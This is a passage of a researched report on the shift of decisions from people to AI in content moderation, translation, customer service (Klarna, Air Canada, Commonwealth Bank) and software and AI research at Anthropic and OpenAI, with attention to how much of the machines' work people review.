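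Regulation can push platforms to automate even when its purpose is accountability. Papaevangelou and Votta found that decisions came much faster when software had detected the content. People did more of the detection for content that TikTok moderated only in France, and the median delay for that content was more than 30 days. They argue that demands for quicker action therefore encourage platforms to automate, at the risk of ignoring context. They also fear that the DSA favours large companies with factory-like moderation over smaller ones that might try other approaches.

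At both YouTube and Meta, a few managers decided on the shift. Someone who tracked only the technology would not have predicted these shifts or the NYSE's move to electronic trading.

### The sector reading

Machines decide most cases on the largest platforms, although the share is known only roughly. TikTok's 91% is the most consistent figure. Meta's share is probably similar if its transparency reports are right, but zero if its statements to the database are taken literally. X's records are too unreliable to use. Even the reliable figures cover only decisions to restrict something.

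No public figure shows how often people review automated decisions. The database has fields for automated detection and automated decisions, but none for a later check by a person. Appeals are a poor substitute because they covered fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals in 2020 and mostly concern posts that a platform took down, not those it wrongly left up.

People write the policies, and most of them work for the platforms. On nearly every platform, more than 99% of statements in the first 100 days cited the company's own terms rather than the law. Staff also set the thresholds and choose the models, but these choices are less visible than a written policy. Meta trains its language models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the reviewers' judgements have in effect become part of the rules. As fewer people make such decisions, Meta will have fewer new examples to train on. According to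 the Financial Times, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch could change many decisions even if nobody edits the policy.

Users can challenge moderation decisions, and EU law gives them rights to do so. At Meta, people will continue to decide the most serious cases, including appeals against account closures and referrals to the police, according to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*. A company can also switch its software off or narrow its task, as Meta did in 2025. Handing cases back to people is harder. YouTube did so in 2020 with reviewers it already had, but a company that has ended its contracts with reviewers would first have to hire and train thousands of people.

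## What machine translation did to translators

EU law makes social media platforms report how many moderation decisions their software takes, but translation agencies have no similar duty to report how much of their output a machine wrote. The evidence comes mostly from translators' employment, their earnings and how often they start from a machine's draft. It covers about twenty years, a much longer period than the moderation records cover.

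### From stored sentences to language models

Researchers tested computer translation on an IBM machine in 1954, but funding shrank after a 1966 report questioned whether it was feasible, according to the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey. In the 1990s many translators adopted software with a translation memory, which stores translations written by people and offers them again when a similar sentence comes up.

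Google Translate, launched in 2006, chose the words itself, using huge collections of bilingual text to estimate the most likely equivalent of each phrase. Google released it as a mobile app in 2010 and switched it to a neural network in 2016, which made its sentences sound more natural. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, available since late 2022, can translate as well as do many other tasks, and users can tell them what tone or terminology to use.

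### Who chooses the words

A translator who starts from an empty page works out what the author meant and then chooses the words. In post-editing, which spread from about 2016, the translator is given a machine translation and can keep its wording, adjust it or start again. The translator still has the final say on each sentence, but the faster they work, the more of the machine's wording stays in the text.

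Low rates push post-editors to work fast. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes an agency that used to offer Petr Čermoch, who translates TV subtitles into Czech, $5 per minute of video, but offered $1.50 after it switched to post-editing. To earn as much per hour, he would have to work 3.3 times as fast, and every correction would slow him down.

Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the newspaper that careful post-editing is two or three times harder than translating, because he has to examine both texts at once. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes online platforms that impose poorly paid post-editing on translators, collect data from their work, and try to automate assigning jobs and evaluating results.

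### The Google Translate study

Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to measure how much machine translation had reduced translator employment. Google Translate became available everywhere in the US at the same time, so comparing national employment before and after its release could not separate its effect from everything else that changed. But some places used it more than others, so they compared 695 local labour markets from 2010, when the app appeared, to see whether translator employment grew more slowly where interest in Google Translate was higher.

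Machine translation slowed growth in translator employment by 0.7 percentage points for each 1% increase in its use, according to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of the research. Frey estimates that without machine translation, about 28,000 more jobs for translators and interpreters would have appeared between 2010 and 2023. These are jobs that firms never created, not dismissals, although VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) describes a decline in employment.

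A city with few translators might use Google Translate more for that reason, so a simple comparison of places could mislead. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, which relies only on differences in use that come from an outside factor. The method assumes that this factor has no other connection with translators' jobs, an assumption that data cannot fully prove. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, to check that their method was not picking up an unrelated trend.

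The total of 28,000 is less certain than the direction of the effect. Comparing places shows how much worse some did than others, but turning that into a national total requires an assumption about what would have happened without machine translation. Translators also work remotely, so when a client in Texas switches to Google Translate, a translator in Ohio may lose a job. A comparison of local markets could assign that loss to the wrong place.

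Gomes, in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, reports another objection: Gabriel Fairman, the founder of the translation company wxrks, says that searches for Google Translate are a poor measure of the job market. Fairman also argues, in Bureau Works' *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators*, that the missing US jobs may exist in other countries. His company has an interest in the answer, but US data cannot rule out a move abroad. Such a move could explain the result without machine translation only if firms had moved more work abroad from the places where Google Translate was most popular.

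Job advertisements show that machine translation also affected people who were never translators. In areas that used it heavily, demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese skills grew less in fields such as business and healthcare, with a milder slowdown in IT and engineering. Tracking only translators would have missed that a second language lost some of its value for workers such as bilingual salespeople.

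### Employment fell late, orders fell early

The number of US translators kept rising for years after free machine translation appeared. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* cites a finding by Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that jobs for interpreters and translators grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, compared with an average of 13.9% for 11 occupations at risk from AI. The Financial Times, however, reports that growth became very slow around 2010. The two sources may have counted different workers, since the newspaper's data leave out freelancers.

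Official forecasts did not predict a decline in translation jobs. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cites BLS projections that demand for translators would increase rapidly, while customer service jobs would decline. Michigan Public (2024) still reported that translator employment was growing and projected to rise about 4% over a decade. But according to the Financial Times, the number of US translators has fallen markedly in the last five years. Their share of all US jobs is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is now consistently below the national average for the first time.

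Orders on freelance marketplaces, which handle only part of the trade, fell about five years before the count of employees did. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* finds that sales of human translation on a large online marketplace fell after Google introduced its neural system in 2016–2017. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a similar study that found a 13–20% fall for routine texts. After the release of ChatGPT, the number of jobs that translators accepted on one platform dropped by a further 9.0% compared with similar freelancers in construction design, according to *AI and Jobs* (2023). The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on major marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after that release.

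Rates fell too. Press.lv's *ИИ уже забрал часть работы* reports on Estonia, and 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) interviews Chinese translators.

| Work | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech TV subtitles, one agency | $5 per minute | $1.50 per minute, for post-editing | Financial Times |
| Legal, financial and academic texts, including Estonian | Full rate per word | About half, for post-editing | Financial Times |
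| Translation in Estonia | About €12 a page in 2019 | Some tenders below €8 a page | Press.lv |
| Written translation in China, per 1,000 characters | 350–500 yuan in 2017, for high-end work | Commonly 150–200 yuan | 虎嗅网 |

The Chinese comparison probably overstates the fall, because the earlier rate is for high-end work and the recent one is for ordinary work. The Estonian one compares an average with the lowest offers.

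Surveys suggest that many European translators are losing income. CNN Portugal's *A Inteligência Artificial está a tirar-me o emprego* (2026) reports that 43% of translators who answered a 2024 Society of Authors survey in the UK said generative AI had reduced their income, and more than a third said they had lost work to it. Arab48's *تراجع الفرص وانخفاض الأجور* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents to a 2025 British survey expected demand and pay to fall. Worried translators may be more likely to answer such surveys.

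### The people who still translate

*Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 381 replies to a survey conducted in August and September 2024. All 2,762 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a UK professional body, were invited to take part. Post-editing made up 23.5% of the respondents' work on average. A third did none, and for 18% it was more than half of their work. The respondents were mostly experienced professionals, with an average of 20 years in the trade, so post-editing is probably more common among translators with less choice.

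Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. "I enjoy doing post-editing work" scored 2.36. Their sense of control over their work scored 2.91, compared with 3.45 among UK academics in a 2019 survey. Translators who did more post-editing felt less in control, less well matched to their jobs and less fairly paid. Post-editing may not be the cause, since translators who lose good clients may both feel worse and accept more post-editing.

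Two thirds of the respondents planned to stay in the profession for at least five years, although 30 of the 212 who wrote comments were considering a change of career. The survey could not reach people who had already left. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing. As they leave the market, less skilled people take their place, so the person checking the text is less likely to notice a subtle mistake.

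Some clients are dropping the human check of machine translations. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the more natural a machine translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. Arab48 describes an academic book in which the software translated a reference to Marx's *Capital* into German as the word for a capital city. A reader who saw only the German might have found the sentence odd without realizing it was a mistranslation.

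### Translating for the European Union

Unlike freelancers, the European Commission's translators are staff, and EU law has to appear in 24 languages, so demand for their work does not depend on a client's budget. The Commission translated more than 100,000 pages into Estonian in a year, and 55 people work on translations into that language, according to Press.lv. If they did everything themselves, each would translate about 1,800 pages a year, or eight per working day. To show how much of this work is delegated to machines, the Commission would also have to publish how many pages began as machine drafts and how thoroughly its staff revised them.

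Timothy McKeon, who worked freelance for EU institutions as a translator of Irish, told CNN that he lost about 70% of his income when this work dried up. The work now on offer is mostly correcting machine output, which he refuses to do because his corrections would train the software. The EU can therefore keep its number of staff translators stable when demand falls by giving freelancers less work. One freelancer's experience cannot show how common such losses are, but a monitor who counted only staff would miss them.

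### The case that translators will do well

Optimists argue that cheaper translation leads people to translate more. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reports that post-edited services cost about 40% less than full human translation and that customers respond by ordering more. If the price drops by 40%, clients have to order about 1.67 times as many words for total spending to stay the same. Frey puts the US translation industry at $33.5 billion in 2012 and $37 billion in 2021, which is growth of about 1.1% a year before inflation, so volume probably rose. Translators' income can still fall, because software companies and agencies take part of the spending.

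Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) cites an OECD study, *Not lost in translation*, as evidence that translation apps had not reduced the number of job advertisements for language professionals. The study covered ten countries from 2015 to 2019, so it offers little evidence about the effects of ChatGPT.

The evidence that expert work persists is stronger, but expert work is a smaller market. Law and medicine still rely on people, partly because mistakes are dangerous and partly because of rules, such as a US health rule requiring human review of some machine translations. Anna, who runs a Chinese translation company, moved into medical work. She told 虎嗅网 that her firm charges up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017, and that its income is steady. Literary translators may also be safer, although Arab48 reports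 that some publishers now have people revise AI drafts of commercial novels.

Translators may also feel more in charge when they choose the tool themselves. Mao and Zheng (2025), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, interviewed 41 translators and surveyed 268 who use generative AI. Those who knew AI well and were confident in their own expertise used it more readily, while relying on it heavily for demanding tasks weakened translators' professional identity. The survey excluded people who do not use these tools, so it provides little evidence about the translators who dislike them most.

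### The sector reading

The share of translation delegated to machines depends on whether one counts all translated text or only paid work. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month, Colliander reports. At 3,000 words a day for 20 days a month, that would take nearly 17 million full-time translators, so people would never have translated most of it. The share of paid work is therefore a better measure of delegation. According to a Chinese industry study cited by 樊 (2026) in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, machines alone complete nearly 30% of translation tasks, and people edit a machine's draft in about 40%.

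Those figures imply that people check roughly 57% of the tasks a machine drafts (40 of every 70), but do not show how carefully. China's translation workforce still grew by 0.9% a year, to 6.87 million. The industry's output fell in 2025, but the official figures leave out AI translation sold by technology companies.

Software developers determine how the machine translates, usually without involving translators. Agencies and clients decide whether a person checks the result and what that person earns. Sakamoto and colleagues found that translators with more direct clients felt more in control, probably because they could negotiate terms without an agency in between.

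Clients can return to human translation as long as enough skilled translators are available, but the supply of new translators is at risk. According to 虎嗅网, clients want only experienced translators, while the cheap jobs that used to provide experience have disappeared or pay too little. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, a leading translation school, plans to close its in-person graduate programmes in 2027, according to 樊. Arab48 reports that applications to European translation courses fell after generative AI appeared but have since begun to recover.

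### What translation predicted for other writing

Neural translation arrived about six years before ChatGPT. Freelance translation orders fell before ChatGPT's release, and that fall was a fair guide to what followed for other writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes falls in demand for freelance writers and others whose work ChatGPT can do. In one study it covers, job advertisements fell most in the kinds of work where people searched most for ways to use ChatGPT.

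Translation was a poor guide to the speed of those falls, which came within about two years of a single product's release. It was also a poor guide to what happened to programmers, who write a different kind of text. The Financial Times reports that AI has so far made experienced programmers more productive, because it took over typing the code and left them to decide what to build. In translation, it took over choosing the words and left people to check them.

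## Customer service, automated and partly reversed

Post-editors see a machine's translation before the client does, but customer service software increasingly writes directly to the customer, who may be the only person to read the reply. Some companies that cut support staff have publicly changed course, including Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments.

### What a support system decides

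Suppose a customer has returned a pair of shoes, but Klarna still asks for payment. A support system works out what the customer wants and looks up the order. It can then answer, for example by explaining that the shop has not yet confirmed the return. It can instead cancel the debt or refund a payment, refuse to do so, or transfer the customer to a person.

Phone menus have long handed callers over by fixed rules, such as "press 2 for returns". A chatbot built on a language model interprets what the customer types and writes its own reply, so nobody at the company has approved the wording.

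Companies have more reason to notice a mistaken refund, which costs them money and shows up in their accounts, than a mistaken refusal, which costs the customer money and which the company may never hear about. The decision whether to pass a customer on to an employee therefore matters most for human control. If the bot wrongly refuses a refund and does not pass the customer on, no employee gets the chance to correct the mistake.

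### Handled is not the same as resolved

Companies usually publish the share of chats that a bot handles, meaning those that end without a staff member joining, but customers care whether the bot solved their problem. Suppose 1,000 customers each start a chat about one problem. The bot finishes 660 chats alone and passes 340 to staff, so it handles 66%. Of the 660 customers, 480 get what they need, 60 give up and 120 come back the next day with the same problem, so the bot has resolved 48% of the 1,000 problems.

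If the bot also finishes the 120 repeat chats alone, without solving anything, it has handled 780 of 1,120 chats, and its failures have raised its score from 66% to 70%. A company can also raise the score by hiding the button that leads to a person.

Resolution is harder to measure because customers who give up look like satisfied ones. A company that counts a problem as solved whenever the customer does not return would report 540 solutions in this example, 60 too many. To detect the overcount, it would have to ask customers afterwards or check a random sample of chats.

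### Klarna's first claims

On 27 February 2024, a month after its AI customer service bot went live, Klarna said the bot had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*, 2024). Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. OpenAI, which supplies the underlying model, lists refunds and returns among the bot's tasks.

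Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, said the company normally needed about 3,000 agents and now needed a little more than 2,000, according to CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024). The bot took two thirds of the chats but replaced only about 23% of the agents (700 of 3,000), so its share of chats greatly overstates how much of the human work it took over. The bot may have handled easier chats, which take less work, and agents may also have spent time on phone calls and emails.

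The satisfaction scores have a similar problem. If the bot handles password resets and people handle disputes, equal scores do not mean equal quality, because people earned theirs on harder cases. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024, found that it recited the help documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. He called it a filter in front of customer support (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

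Klarna had bought its customer service from outside suppliers, so none of the 700 agents were its own employees. Siemiatkowski calculated the expected saving of $40 million as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. That is about $57,000 for each agent it no longer needed. He also said that none of the roughly 800 people Klarna had laid off in 2022 were customer service agents.

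Klarna's staff numbers are therefore a poor measure of the bot's effect on customer service agents. Its filing for a stock market listing, quoted by Banking Dive (2025), shows that full-time employees fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, and attributes part of the reduction to AI. But agents employed by a supplier could lose their jobs, or move to another client's calls, without changing either number.

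### The turn in May 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". CX Dive (2025) reported that the company wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person. Klarna planned to recruit students, professionals and entrepreneurs to work remotely and choose their own hours, much as Uber drivers do. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* called this a U-turn in hiring policy.

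The return to people was small at first. Ivanova reports that two of these agents had started work. The company still did not replace employees who left, and a spokesperson described it as "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski had already told CBS News in 2024 that customers should keep the option of speaking to a person, so that promise was not entirely new.

He also planned to replace some of the thousands of outsourced agents with the new recruits. In those cases the recruits would take work from other people rather than from the bot, which Klarna said still handled two thirds of inquiries.

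A week later Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the headlines about a retreat were wrong and that the company was giving AI more work. According to an extract in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, the bot was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, which had previously taken about 800 people; at launch it could not, for example, tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service. In its third-quarter earnings call in November, Klarna (2025) put the figure at 853 full-time jobs and the saving at $60 million.

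| Date of claim | Volume | Equivalent full-time agents | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2.3 million conversations in the first month | 700 | $40 million expected in 2024 |
| May 2025 | 1.3 million errands a month | About 800 | Not given |
| November 2025 | Not given | 853 | $60 million, period not stated |

From the first row to the second, the volume falls by more than 40% while the number of equivalent agents rises. Several conversations may make up one errand, the bot may have moved on to longer cases, or Klarna may have changed how it converts chats into equivalent agents. Outsiders can't tell which without Klarna's formula.

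Some of the 2025 figures may not be new measurements. Klarna told CX Dive in May that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25% since launch. Its February 2024 announcement gave the same 25% and a drop from 11 minutes to 2, which is a fall of 82%. If Klarna was repeating its launch results, they don't show how the bot performed during the year when its chief executive thought quality had suffered.

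Both common accounts of the case are partly true. Klarna went back to hiring people for customer service, and its chief executive admitted a mistake. It also kept the bot, widened its tasks and claimed that the bot was doing 22% more work than at launch. But Klarna had 32% more active users in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, so the bot's share of all customer service work may have stayed level or even fallen even as its workload grew.

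Spending on customer service and operations also rose, from $42 million to $50 million a quarter, CX Dive (2025) reported in November. Costs grew by 19% while active users grew by 32%, so Klarna spent about 10% less per active user, which is consistent with a saving. But the saving is measured against what Klarna would have spent without the bot, which no outsider can observe.

Klarna also had a reason to promote its automation. It listed its shares in New York in September 2025. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that the push to cut costs coincided with preparations for the listing. She thought customers had complained because the bot gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions. Klarna said satisfaction had not dropped.

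### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Salesforce, a US software company, made a larger cut than Klarna. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that AI agents had allowed him to reduce support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of the affected workers to other jobs, which accounts for only part of the reduction of about 4,000. Salesforce sells these AI agents to other companies, so his statement also advertised its product.

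In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. Weeks later, in August, the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to assess the jobs as redundant, and let the staff stay.

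The bank cancelled the redundancies but kept the bot. Its mistake was to cut jobs based on a forecast of how many calls the bot would prevent, and the union could challenge that forecast because its members could see the queues. Klarna's outsourced agents had no similar say in the company's decisions.

McDonald's went further and, Ivanova reports, ended a three-year trial of AI order-taking at its drive-throughs. The system had made mistakes such as an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Taking orders is simpler than resolving a billing dispute, but a drive-through has a worker at the window who can take over immediately, so the system was easy to withdraw.

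### What managers say in surveys

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, surveyed 163 customer service leaders in March 2025, and 95% planned to keep human agents. That figure is a poor guide to how many agents they would keep, because it would include a manager planning to keep ten out of a hundred. Gartner also predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon the plan.

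A Gartner survey of 321 service leaders in October 2025 is more useful because it covered changes that had already happened. Only 20% said they had reduced the number of agents because of AI. In early 2026 Gartner predicted that half of the companies that had made such cuts would rehire by 2027, often under different job titles. If so, a count of "customer service agents" would miss some of the people rehired.

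Service leaders may understate cuts, since few managers want to describe their own department as replaceable. Chief executives may overstate them. In a 2025 IBM survey, 2,000 chief executives reported that only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the whole company. Almost two thirds said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits. The survey covered AI projects of every kind. IBM sells help with such projects, so it has an interest in showing that companies struggle with them.

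Most of the evidence on customers' views comes from companies that sell contact-centre software. CX Dive cites a Verint survey in which more than two thirds of customers had had a bad experience with a chatbot, and a Five9 survey in which 86% thought empathy and human connection mattered more than a quick response. The Five9 result doesn't show whether customers would wait twenty minutes for a more empathetic response.

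### An early assistant for human agents

Before Klarna let a bot talk to customers, it gave its agents an assistant that helped them work faster. The best-known study of such a tool, *Generative AI at Work* (2023) by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,179 support agents at a company that sold business software. That company's assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, and the agent decided whether to use them.

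The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. Those with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months of experience who did not.

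This is probably because the software had learned from the best agents' chats and passed their methods on to beginners. Experts gained little because they already knew most of what it suggested. The study covers one company and a tool from before ChatGPT, so 14% is not an estimate of what current systems can do.

If the number of issues stays the same, a 14% productivity gain means the company needs about 12% fewer agents. But agents with an assistant still decide what to send. When a company lets the software send its own replies, as Klarna did, the software keeps using what it learned from experienced agents after they have left. Beginners, who gained most from the assistant, then lose the easy chats they used to learn from.

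### Where the jobs are

The US had about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects a 5% fall by 2034. They work in shops and bank offices as well as call centres. The payroll study of young workers found declines in occupations exposed to AI, and customer service is one of those occupations.

Outsourcing employment has kept rising in the Philippines, a major centre for outsourced calls. The industry's trade association counted about 1.8 million jobs in 2024, roughly 100,000 more than the year before. That total includes software, accounting and other office services, so call-centre jobs could have fallen while the total rose. The association has little reason to look for such a fall, because it promotes the industry.

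Customer service jobs could rise in the Philippines and fall in the US without any automation, if companies moved calls abroad. These trends could also hide automation, because a supplier that loses one client's simple chats to a bot may take on another client's complicated calls and employ as many people as before. Klarna's case would not have shown up in either country's statistics, since 700 jobs are too few to register and the company's suppliers could have spread the loss over several countries.

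### Who answers for the chatbot's mistakes

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected both arguments, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. It ordered the airline to pay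 about C$812, including interest and fees.

The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, so the bot may have been an older kind that returned prewritten text. Press reports such as PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* nevertheless treat the case as a warning about generative AI inventing answers. The tribunal's reasoning did not depend on which kind of bot it was.

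The decision does not bind other courts, and it offers customers limited protection in practice. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and was willing to pursue a few hundred dollars through a tribunal, but most customers would probably have given up. Still, the decision gives companies a reason to check what their bots promise, because they can't treat the software as a separate entity.

### The sector reading

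No public figure shows what share of customer service decisions machines make. Klarna's bot handles two thirds of chats, but at launch this amounted to less than a quarter of the agents' work. A useful figure would count answers, refunds, refusals and handovers separately, since a bot that answers most questions but cannot refuse a refund has much less authority than its share of chats suggests.

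Klarna has given a rare indication of how much of its bot's work people review. Siemiatkowski said on the earnings call that staff inspect about 5,000 customer interactions a week in detail. The bot handles 1.3 million errands a month, or about 300,000 a week, so people would be checking less than 2% of its work even if every inspection concerned the bot. The true rate is probably lower, because he described the inspections as a way to improve the product and they may cover other parts of the service.

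Managers set the refund policy and choose which tasks the bot may perform, while the model's developer determines much of how the bot interprets requests. Customers can get a decision reversed if they reach a person with the power to change it, and some laws are now meant to guarantee that they can reach one. Companies can return work to people more easily in customer service than in content moderation because outsourcing firms already employ trained agents. But Leggett thought Klarna had lost people who knew its business well, and new recruits cannot immediately replace that knowledge.

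Interpreting a reversal requires knowing whether the AI's role shrank. If quality problems had led Klarna to take decisions back from its bot, the bot's share of chats would have fallen, or staff would have regained whole types of case. Klarna reported neither. The rehiring looks more like an adjustment, in which people took on some of the difficult conversations while the bot's range continued to grow. Someone who followed only the hiring news in May 2025 would have recorded it as a retreat from automation.

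That adjustment may not last. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Siemiatkowski expects Klarna's own staff to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, largely because of AI. In June 2025 he said that speaking to a real person would become "a VIP thing" that customers might pay extra for (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025, *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future*). Companies could then employ more people in customer service than they do now and still leave customers who don't pay with nobody to ask when the bot refuses them.

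## Software and AI research, the newest case

Language models like the one behind Klarna's chatbot also write software, and since 2024 they have probably changed programming faster than machines changed any of the older sectors. The first coding assistants suggested a few lines at a time, which the programmer copied into a file. In 2025 AI developers began to offer coding agents, programs that edit whole files, run the result, read the error messages and try again. According to *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, the amount of code each of the company's engineers produced stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise once its model, Claude, could run code as well as suggest it.

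Programming suits these models because a computer can check much of the work. A wrong word in a translation may go unnoticed for years, but a faulty program often fails its tests within minutes, and the agent can use the failure to correct itself. The work is already digital, and a team can usually undo a bad change. The people who build language models are also programmers, so they could try the tools on their own work first.

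### The same model in every sector

An AI model that repairs software can also draft contracts, and its developer sells it to both software companies and law firms. The automation of programming therefore shares a cause with automation in other sectors more clearly than the automation of stock trading did. Trading programs can only trade, so the NYSE's switch to electronic trading gave law firms no new tool.

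Coding agents are already spreading to other kinds of work. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds, and found that more of them were giving coding agents to staff in non-technical jobs. About two thirds of the companies had hired less because of AI, but only two reported that workers had lost their jobs to it. Companies that tried AI and gave it up are probably missing from a sample of Anthropic's customers.

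A shared model also shortens the warning period, perhaps to months instead of the six years or more between Nasdaq and the NYSE. AI research could shorten it further, because any better model that AI helps build can go on sale to every sector at once.

### What "written by AI" counts

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This probably understates Claude's share, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Google has put its own share of AI-written code at 75%, but the two figures are comparable only if the companies count the same things.

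Anthropic later reported a higher figure in its filing for a stock market listing, stating that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more by a looser count that included scripts and experimental code. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore reflect a change of definition.

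Even a precise measure of how much code AI writes would be weak evidence of who makes the decisions. Suppose one engineer specifies every function and has Claude type it, while another asks Claude to make a website faster and accepts whatever comes back. Claude writes all the code in both cases, but only the second engineer has delegated the design. Compilers, which turn readable code into processor instructions, have written most of those instructions for decades without anyone concluding that programmers had lost control.

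### An index of who leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how the work is divided between people and AI. It uses a scale for rating individual research tasks that the research organisation Epoch AI proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the work |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
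| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the result |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The important step for a monitor is from level 3 to level 4, where the person stops making decisions along the way and mainly judges the result. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (level 4) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, so Claude collaborated (level 3) on at least 64% of it. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

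Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If a newer model rated the August records, the change of rater could explain part of the rise, much as the CDC's flu figures changed when its case definition did. Anthropic could test this by having one model rate both months and asking people to rate a random sample.

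People might also disagree about the ratings. Epoch AI calls its own scores "quite subjective" and warns that future systems may make progress in ways that a list of today's human tasks would miss. The index combines tasks of very different importance, so an AI that led a quarter of them might still have no say in what the next model is for. A rating of 4 doesn't show whether the person who approved the result understood it.

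OpenAI's milestone has similar limits. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

Company accounts could provide a check that does not depend on an AI rater. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the capital share of research spending, which rises when a company spends more on computing relative to people. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a related comparison from Anthropic's filing, in which the value of the company's own use of Claude passed its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in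 April 2026. Anthropic valued that use at the prices customers pay, so the actual cost is probably lower.

### When code outruns its reviewers

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the main version. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

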